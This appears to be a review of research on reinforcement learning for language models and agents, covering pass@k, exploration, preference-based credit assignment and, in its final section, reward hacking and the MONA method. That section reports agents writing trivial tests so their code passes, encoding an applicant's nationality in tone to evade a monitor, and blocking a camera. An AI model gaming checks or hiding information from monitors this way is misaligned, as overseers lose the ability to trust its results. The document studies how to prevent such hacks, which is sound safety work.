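The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, researchers make $n \ge k$ attempts, count the successes $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that include a success. Ten attempts contain 120 different sets of three. If two of the ten succeeded, 56 of those sets contain only failures, so pass@3 is 53%.

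Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a count of the problems that the model can solve at all. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. If the trained model stays ahead, it has probably learned to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in a practical number of attempts.

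Pass@1 and pass@256 can also move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 30% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on another. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Luck can inflate pass@k. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when few answers are possible, a model given many attempts will eventually get the right one by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. "Unsolvable" is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

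Even when the starting model has a high pass@k, training may not find the solutions. GRPO often samples only eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. The starting model can produce that solution, but exploration is still the obstacle to learning it.

### The dispute over reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so no other training affected the comparison. The trained models did better when $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. As $k$ reached the tens or hundreds,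 the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's correct answers to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

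In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. On new problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 was about 43 points below the pretrained model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the algorithms are far from fully using what the pretrained model can do. Part of the gap may be due to luck, but it suggests that training missed a great deal of correct behaviour because it was rare.

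Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve above the pretrained model's, so the network's size alone doesn't explain the limit.

The same year, Liu and colleagues reported that longer training with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) brought gains even on tasks where the starting model had failed. This directly challenges Yue and colleagues, who had seen coverage shrink as training went on. But the two projects trained their models differently, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

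Later work suggests that training makes some problems solvable while making others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so total pass@256 hid the gains. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) avoids this by separately counting the problems solved by both of two models, by only one, and by neither.

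The same work on overtraining found that updates restricted to the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while updates on easier problems could lower it. The model may still be able to solve some of these hardest problems, since a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts fails eight times in a row 85% of the time.

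The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when training started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

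*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model and does not expand it, but this replication is weak evidence. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model already contains. This is almost true by definition if "contains" covers anything with a probability above zero, but if it means success within a few hundred attempts, the problems that became solvable are counterexamples. By late 2026, the evidence supported the narrower claim that ordinary reinforcement learning does teach a model to solve some problems that the starting model practically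 never solves, but that the model often loses more than it gains, especially if training continues on problems it already solves.

Worked solutions from another model can help training reach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems: ten that had taken the model more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved in 256. The model imitated these solutions and then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting level, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Two of the three tests were AIME papers with only 30 problems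 each, but averaging over five models makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance.

### Do agents gain more than reasoners?

An agent can use the information it finds to decide what to look for next, and sampling more answers cannot replace this. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so no number of single-search attempts can replace the second search. The researchers therefore vary both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed per attempt.

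They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 questions, either with GRPO or by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of the 100 problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt allowed up to five searches, except on the mathematics problems, which served as a control and allowed none.

| Problems | Starting model | After imitation | After GRPO |
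|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five problems and lost one. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, but it may be chance. On mathematics, a control that neither kind of training covered, the GRPO model gained three problems and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because GRPO solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitator did not, while the imitator solved only one that GRPO did not.

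Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, on four benchmarks that included coding and database queries. Their lead shrank under tight turn limits, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after training and compared its next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of situations in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the action, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained model finished 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Training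 had mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which is possible only if it has turns left. This result also weakens calculations that treat every failed turn as the end of an attempt.

Each action was still fairly ordinary for the starting model, but on a set of command-line tasks, the trained model was typically about $e^{228}$ times as likely as the starting model to write its successful attempts word for word. This ratio exaggerates how new the behaviour was, since the starting model could have taken the same actions with different reasoning. But it illustrates how small changes at every turn can add up to trajectories that the starting model would almost never produce.

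*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 14 pairs of openly available models, each a pretrained model and its developer's finished version. Each model made up to 128 attempts per task on three agent benchmarks. The finished models were more accurate on a single attempt, but with more attempts the pretrained models overtook them in most settings. In WebShop, the pretrained Gemma model with 31 billion parameters solved 87.6% of tasks at least once, while the finished version solved 56%. The finished version solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, while the pretrained model solved none that reliably.

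This comparison includes everything the developers did after pretraining, which they have not fully disclosed. Oh and colleagues also gave the pretrained models a simple prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. On one benchmark, this raised the average pass@32 of eight pretrained models from 15% to 49%. The finished models used the standard set-up because they performed worse with the forgiving one. Still, Oh and colleagues report the same kind of loss after reinforcement learning on a single domain, so the other training cannot fully explain it.

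Model size may account for some of the disagreement. In WebShop, the pretrained Gemma model with 31 billion parameters overtook its finished version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter model hadn't after 128. Zhai's model and the one in Zhu's closer analysis were both small. Golubev and colleagues' software agent is a counterexample. It has 72 billion parameters, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 31% to 58% during training. However, ten attempts are too few to show whether the original model would have caught up.

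### When early successes are rare

In *TRCA*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent failed 96.5% of its attempts at long tasks early in training, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. If all the tasks had been equally hard, about 75% of groups of eight would have contained no success, so the few successes were concentrated in easier tasks.

Training can still start from there, because about two groups will contain a success if an update covers 16 tasks. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same model's success rate in ALFWorld as 4.1% before training and 72.8% after ordinary GRPO. As the agent learns the easier tasks, it probably picks up skills that help with the harder ones.

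Demonstrations are the most direct remedy, but they have to suit the agent. Golubev and colleagues' agent nearly doubled its success rate by imitating its own successful attempts before reinforcement learning. But the model that Zhai and colleagues trained to imitate demonstrations solved four fewer dependent-search problems than the starting model. They assembled the demonstrations from annotations of which documents contained the answer, so the demonstrations may not have shown how to recover from a search that finds nothing useful. Cai and colleagues avoided large-scale imitation and used demonstrations only for problems at the edge of the model's ability.

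### Starting near the goal

A curriculum can make success common without changing the reward. Suppose the task is to cool an apple and put it on a table. Du and colleagues first start the agent near the end of a successful trajectory, perhaps with the cooled apple already in hand. Once the agent succeeds reliably, they move the starting point a little earlier, and they repeat this until the agent can complete the task from the beginning. A forward stage then starts the agent from the beginning and lets it explore situations the recorded trajectory never reached.

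They combine this with a form of branching. The agent samples eight short openings from the same point, and the method groups those that end in the same place. From each distinct endpoint $e$, the agent makes two attempts to finish. The average result is the endpoint's value, $\hat V(e)$. If $m(e)$ openings reach endpoint $e$, each gets the advantage

$$A^{L}(e) = \hat V(e) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e'} m(e')\,\hat V(e')$$

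Suppose six openings lead to the fridge, where one of the two attempts succeeds, and two lead to a cupboard that already holds a cold apple, where both succeed. The fridge has a value of 0.5 and the cupboard a value of 1, so the average over the eight openings is 0.625. Openings that reach the cupboard get +0.375 and those that reach the fridge get −0.125. For the rest of the task, the method compares the two attempts from the same endpoint, so the successful attempt from the fridge gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. Both attempts from the cupboard get 0 because both succeeded.

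The table shows success rates in WebShop for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including two different scores for GRPO.

| Method | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 |
| GRPO, as quoted by Du and colleagues | 56.8 |
| GRPO, in the *TRCA* comparison | 71.4 |
| Backward stage only | 68.8 |
| Backward and forward stages | 74.7 |
| Both stages with the paired advantages | 80.2 |
| TRCA | 78.4 |

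The full method scores 23 points above the GRPO score that Du and colleagues copied from earlier work, but fewer than nine points above the higher GRPO score, which also beats the backward stage alone. In the internal comparisons, which are more reliable, the forward stage adds about six points and the paired advantages add another five or six. Du and colleagues' table doesn't include a run without the backward stage, so it doesn't show how much starting near the goal contributed. GACA, which changes only credit assignment, reached 81.0% on the same benchmark without using any recorded successes.

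The method needs a successful trajectory for each training task and an environment that can restart from the middle of that trajectory. If every attempt from every endpoint fails, both advantages are zero and the method stalls.

### Rewarding progress in failed attempts

TRCA does not need successful trajectories. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task. Each condition describes useful evidence (such as seeing an apple), a completed step (such as picking it up) or an invalid action. During training, the environment's responses show which conditions each action meets, so no judge model has to read the attempt.

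The smaller part of the reward pays for every useful action and penalises invalid ones. The larger part pays only for conditions that the agent has not met before in the same attempt:

$$r_t^{B} = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_t = \sum_{c} \frac{r^c}{M_c}\,n_{c,t}$$

Here $c$ is the kind of condition, either evidence or completed steps, $r^c$ is the total reward available for that kind, $M_c$ is the number of conditions on the list, and $n_{c,t}$ is how many the agent has met by turn $t$. If four steps share 1 point, each earns 0.25 the first time the agent completes it and nothing afterwards, so an agent that picks up the apple, puts it down and picks it up again gets no second reward from this term.

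In a sample of failed attempts, human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of actions still contained a useful signal of this kind. This signal helps most early in training. In ALFWorld tasks that involve moving two objects, TRCA reached a 69.2% success rate after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO had reached 46.7% after 6,400. Over all ALFWorld tasks, the smaller model scored 92.0% with TRCA, compared with 77.9% for GRPO and a quoted 86.7% for GiGPO. But TRCA also compares turns from similar situations, as GiGPO does, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement over GRPO.

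Success in ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3% when TRCA rewarded only newly met conditions. Both parts of the reward depend on a language model correctly specifying in advance what counts as progress. That is easy for household chores with fixed steps, but for a software bug whose cause nobody has found, a list of conditions could reward the agent for reading the wrong files.

### Keeping attempts varied

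Even an agent that explores well at first can stop exploring as training makes its successful habits more common. Wang and colleagues described an example, the "echo trap". In their single-turn game, the agent at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might mean. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at update 40, an early warning that the attempts had become alike. The average reward collapsed at update 90.

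Wang and colleagues responded by training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. In Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of tasks delayed PPO's collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping half prevented it. GRPO benefited less. The models had half a billion parameters and may collapse more easily than larger ones. The filter also drops tasks on which every attempt fails, so it helps preserve variety but doesn't help the agent learn to solve those tasks.

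Raising the temperature makes an agent's attempts more varied, but it also makes the agent less reliable on tasks it can already do. Oh and colleagues therefore raise the temperature for hard tasks and lower it for easy ones. In two agent environments, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks solved in repeated attempts, compared with a fixed temperature. The result suggests that some of the lost coverage came from poor sampling during training. Temperature doesn't explain all of the loss, though, because when Yue and colleagues raised it after training until their reasoning model's outputs were as random as the pretrained model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the pretrained one at large $k$.

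Yue and colleagues tried a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might also be expected to preserve variety. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

Novelty bonuses are less common in this work than they were in robotics. Zhai and colleagues trained one version of their agent with a bonus of 0.1 whenever an attempt retrieved a set of documents new to the current batch. The gains in their main comparison came from plain GRPO, without the bonus.

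### Old remedies and a new source of guidance

Most of these remedies resemble earlier work on robots and Atari games. Du and colleagues trace the backward curriculum to robot learning in 2017, and the 2018 method that learned Montezuma's Revenge from one recording also started near the end and worked backwards. Demonstrations helped Atari agents much as they helped Cai's models. TRCA's partial rewards resemble the human judges' preference for any progress towards passing a car in Enduro. Because TRCA gives each reward only once, it avoids a problem with the human-trained Atari agents, which sometimes repeated a promising but useless action.

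The main difference is that a language model can write the list of useful steps or supply the worked solutions, whereas an Atari project needed a person to play or watch the game. Rewarding novelty also matters less, because a pretrained agent already knows roughly what opening a fridge does. PEBBLE's robots lacked such knowledge at first and gained it by practising with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

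The clearest evidence that exploration limits language models comes from mathematics, where ordinary training barely changed pass@256 but adding a handful of outside solutions raised it by almost ten points. In ALFWorld and WebShop, researchers have found that early successes are rare, and progress rewards seem to speed up learning. But GRPO achieves most of the same improvement without those rewards, and better credit assignment alone produces similar final scores, so the difficulty of exploration seems to slow learning in these environments more than it prevents it.

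The argument that there is an exploration barrier for software repairs of 60 turns or more relies mostly on low success rates. Golubev and colleagues dropped the tasks that their agent had never solved. Finding out how many of those tasks only needed better exploration would require training on the ones with a known solution, with and without help.

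## Can people or models judge whole agent trajectories by comparison?

Most of the evidence about language agents comes from tasks whose result a program can check. No program can check whether a research report is useful or whether a lesson helped a student, so training agents for such work requires a judge. In the 2017 experiments, people needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips. An agent's trajectory of 60,000 tokens is about 45,000 words long, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Comparing two of them takes most of a working day and yields at most one bit of information. The judge could skim the file contents and test output that make up much of the text, but might miss an important line.

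Comparing single turns is quicker and can supply up to one bit per turn, but the judge has to predict what each turn will lead to. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well and can either answer anyway or ask for more details. A judge can hardly tell which is better without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a good strategy. Judges comparing short clips of robots faced the same problem, but a robot's next second is much easier to predict than the next 40 turns of a software repair.

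### Comparing finished conversations

Lang and colleagues chose to compare whole conversations. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), does not turn comparisons into scores. It uses a preference model that takes two finished conversations and predicts the probability that the judge prefers the first. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

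This goal makes sense even if preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A judge might prefer a lively lesson to a thorough one, a thorough one to a short one, and a short one to a lively one.

A critic then assigns credit to turns. For a reply $y$ at point $x$ in a conversation, it estimates $Q(x,y)$, the chance that the finished conversation will beat another one by the same policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each update changes the policy to

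$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(x,y)}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that lessons in which the teacher first asks how the student likes to learn win 70% of their comparisons, and lessons that open with a lecture win 40%. With $\eta = 2$, and leaving the penalty aside, the update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

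Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on simulated lessons of about ten turns. The teacher was a language model with 770 million or 3 billion parameters that started each lesson without information about how the student preferred to learn. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences based on a written description of good teaching. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on judgments of single turns, in which the judge compared two replies by their effect on the whole lesson.

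The fairest test of the two kinds of feedback uses an ordinary reward model for both. In Gemini's comparisons, the teacher trained on whole lessons beat the one trained on single turns 55% of the time with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one. A variant of MTPO beat the single-turn teacher more often, 72% of the time with the smaller model and over 90% with the larger one.

Showing the judge what happened after each reply did not fix the problems with single-turn feedback. When a smaller judge model evaluated the results, teachers trained this way did about as well as teachers whose judge had to guess what would happen. Lang and colleagues point out that what happens after a reply depends on the policy being trained, so these records become misleading as training changes the policy.

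The MTPO variant, which generates its lessons with a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, beat plain MTPO in 56% of comparisons, perhaps because its lessons varied more, which made comparing them more informative. In a simulated car dealership, where the true reward was the sale price, MTPO averaged 57.1 using only comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the price averaged 58.4. One bit of feedback per conversation was therefore enough at this length, but a program could supply as many bits as training needed.

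### Comparing successes with failures

ETO, the method that Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trial and Error*, needs neither a critic nor a judge. The agent first learns to imitate expert trajectories, then attempts the same tasks itself. The environment's final reward decides whether the expert's trajectory or the agent's is better, and the agent trains on the pair with the DPO loss, treating each trajectory as one long response. Only the agent's own words count towards a trajectory's probability:

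$$\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

where $u$ is the task, $a_j$ is an action and $o_j$ is the environment's reply. The loss pushes down every action in the worse trajectory, including the good ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the mistake came much later.

The table shows the average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, for agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld scores are for kinds of task that the agents had not seen in training.

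| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, then ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

PPO's score in ALFWorld probably reflects how hard it was to get PPO working in 2024, since later experiments with a newer model of similar size reached 80%. The gains over imitation are better evidence that comparing whole trajectories can help, at least when the expert needs only about 5 to 14 turns.

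Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. They replayed the expert's trajectory up to some step, let the agent choose the next action, and used the final reward to judge that action. The average reward in WebShop fell to 8.3. Gentler training settings brought it back to 62.8, still slightly below imitation alone, probably because the final reward is a very noisy measure of a single action. As with Self-Credit's altered versions, assigning credit to single steps inaccurately was worse than giving every step the same credit.

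ETO also depends on having good trajectories to compare. Without expert trajectories, the untrained model averaged 17.9 in WebShop, and training it on comparisons between its own attempts lowered this to 12.5. Training it on its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and training on comparisons then added less than three points. Even with expert trajectories, repeating the cycle eventually hurt performance, which Song and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a fixed set of tasks and demonstrations.

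Applying DPO to trajectories creates another credit problem. DPO's derivation assumes the policy generates all the text, but part of a trajectory comes from the environment. If one trajectory is preferred because of a lucky search result, the loss still credits the agent's words. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, lists other attempts to adapt preference training to multiple turns, including DMPO and multi-turn DPO.

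### Continuing the conversation twice

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, get a turn-level signal from judgments of whole conversations. Their method, REFUEL, lets the current policy talk to a simulated user, picks a random turn, and has the policy write two replies, $y$ and $y'$, from that point. It then continues both conversations to the end, and an existing reward model scores them as $R$ and $R'$. Training minimises

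$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right]^2$$

where $s$ is the conversation before the two replies and $\pi_t$ is the policy before the update. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1, training tries to multiply the odds of the first reply against the second by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

The result of a single pair of continuations depends a lot on luck, but on average $R - R'$ equals the difference in value between the two replies. The judge doesn't have to predict how the conversation would go after either reply, because both continuations have already happened. The method requires going back to the middle of a conversation, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with a real one.

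Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's side of the conversation to the original model's. REBEL uses the same loss as their method but trains the model only on its last reply.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, recorded conversations | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
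| REBEL, its own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that REFUEL beat the much larger Llama model in long conversations, but it won only at turns 4 and 5, by three to four points, and clearly lost on average. The comparison with REBEL is more useful. Training on the model's own conversations instead of recorded ones added 7.5 points. Training every turn according to its long-term effect added another 2.4, which is about the standard error of a single win rate in a test of 500 prompts. In these short conversations, the source of the training conversations mattered more than how credit was divided among the turns.

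### Showing the critic the answer

A judge who already knows the solution can evaluate a single turn without guessing how the task will end. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train an agent that writes Python functions with a simulated colleague. The agent gets a vague description and can ask questions for up to ten rounds. The colleague answers from the reference code, and ten hidden unit tests are used to check whether the result is correct.

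The critic also sees the reference code, which the agent never does. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better result ($+$) than the other ($-$), by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the agent's turn, $c$ is the reference code, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss and $A$ is the critic's estimate of the turn's advantage.

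This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, so a single comparison still pushes every turn in the better conversation equally. The reference code helps the critic find a pattern across many comparisons. If the code treats orders above $50 differently, a critic given the code can rate a question about large orders as useful immediately, whereas one given only the conversation cannot determine whether the question is relevant until the colleague answers.

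After training the critic, Zhou and colleagues have the policy write 16 candidate replies for each turn. The critic ranks them, and the policy trains with DPO to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. In effect, the critic converts comparisons of whole conversations into comparisons of single turns. The table shows how many of the 1,000 test tasks an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved.

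| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Its own successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

When its critic was not given the reference code, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO, which has no critic. The full method also did worse than DPO when both had only 3,000 training examples, because the critic needs data too. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the full method's lead over DPO shrank from 6.0 points to 3.8.

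These results are encouraging for tasks with known solutions, such as programming and mathematics problems for which developers can collect them. They are less useful for research reports, where several different answers may be good and nobody has written a reference answer.

### Replacing the human judge

None of these four projects had people compare its agent's trajectories. ETO and SWEET-RL used rewards computed by a program, REFUEL used a reward model, and Lang and colleagues used a model judge with a rubric of written criteria.

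A rubric can make a long trajectory easier to judge by replacing one large question with several small ones. For example, a judge can check whether an agent ran the tests after its last change by reading a few lines of the log. But a rubric, like TRCA's lists of useful steps, rewards only behavior its author thought of.

Unreliable judges need many more comparisons to provide the same information, even when their mistakes are random. A judge who picks the better trajectory 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits per comparison, while one who does so 60% of the time provides about 0.03 and so needs about 18 times as many comparisons. A model can make them more cheaply than a person, but more comparisons do not correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

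Zhou and colleagues found such a bias when they had an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model compare candidate replies. They gave the model the reference code and let the agent use whichever reply the model chose. The agent's success rate improved only a little, because length and formatting easily distracted the model from whether a reply would help. A larger model might judge better.

Lang and colleagues checked one model judge against another. The smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, ranked their main methods in the same order as Gemini Ultra. This agreement gives some confidence in averages over a thousand or more lessons, but little in either judge's verdict on a particular pair, and two models can share a bias. The lessons lasted only about ten turns, so neither check shows how well a judge would compare software repairs of 64 turns or more.

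Zhang argues that uncalibrated verdicts from judges and critics are only proxies for an action's effect. One way to calibrate a judge is to compare its preferences with the results of branching from restored states, much as Kazemnejad and colleagues tested their critic. Of the 42 methods Zhang audited, 32 try to address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

Chen and colleagues also warn of a problem when training and evaluation use similar judgments of progress. If both treat reading many files as progress, training will teach the agent to read many files and the evaluation will show an improvement. A final check that does not rely on the same judge can reveal the error, but tasks that need a judge often have no such check.

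### When accurate credit is the problem

Better credit assignment is desirable only if the reward measures what people want. Otherwise, an agent can get a high reward for behaviour its designers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A model judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and that the agent's code passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Adding the judge's score to the fraction of tests passed gives returns of 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. If the agent writes each kind half the time,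 the average return is 1.65, so trivial tests have an advantage of +0.25 and thorough ones −0.25. This credit is accurate because trivial tests cause the higher reward. A more accurate critic, or more branches from the same point, would only help the agent learn to write trivial tests sooner.

Farquhar and colleagues stop this by not letting credit flow back from later steps. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), looks only at the current step:

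$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \left[r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful she expects the action to be later. In the example, both kinds of test get 0.9 and neither has an advantage. An overseer who values coverage could approve more of the thorough tests.

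The agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to act as the critic and estimate the long-term value of each step, much as a judge does when she responds to regret. Process feedback alone does not have this effect, because under ordinary training an agent rewarded at every step still counts later rewards. It can therefore gain from an early step that makes a later check easier to fool.

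Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods on identical rewards in three environments:

- **Writing tests.** Gemini 1.5 Flash agents with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them. Their measured reward was higher than that of the MONA agents, but their code did worse on a separate set of good tests.
- **Loan decisions.** The agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicts the correct answer, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA agent made about as many correct decisions as possible without using nationality.
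- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid game, the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan experiment also shows why the overseer has to predict results instead of observing them. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the result, the agent learned to hide nationality in a way that influenced the copy. REFUEL and VinePPO also measure the value of a step by finishing the task from that step. The methods that assign credit most accurately therefore remove most of MONA's protection.

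### What the protection costs

An agent that learns only from an overseer's foresight will rarely learn a good strategy that the overseer would not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. MONA would struggle to teach such a move because few overseers would have approved it.

Lang and colleagues' experiment with simulated lessons suggests how much worse agents could perform when trained with MONA. Their single-turn teachers resemble MONA agents, because the judge considered each reply's effect on the whole lesson and training did not pass credit back from later turns. With the larger model, Gemini preferred these teachers only 18% of the time over teachers trained on whole lessons with the same kind of reward model. But Gemini had also supplied the preferences for training. In the test-writing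 experiment, agents with ordinary training scored higher on their training reward but did worse on a separate measure. The lessons had no such measure, so some of the gap between the teachers could be due to reward hacking.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. The programming agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is uncertain how small that is for a highly capable system.

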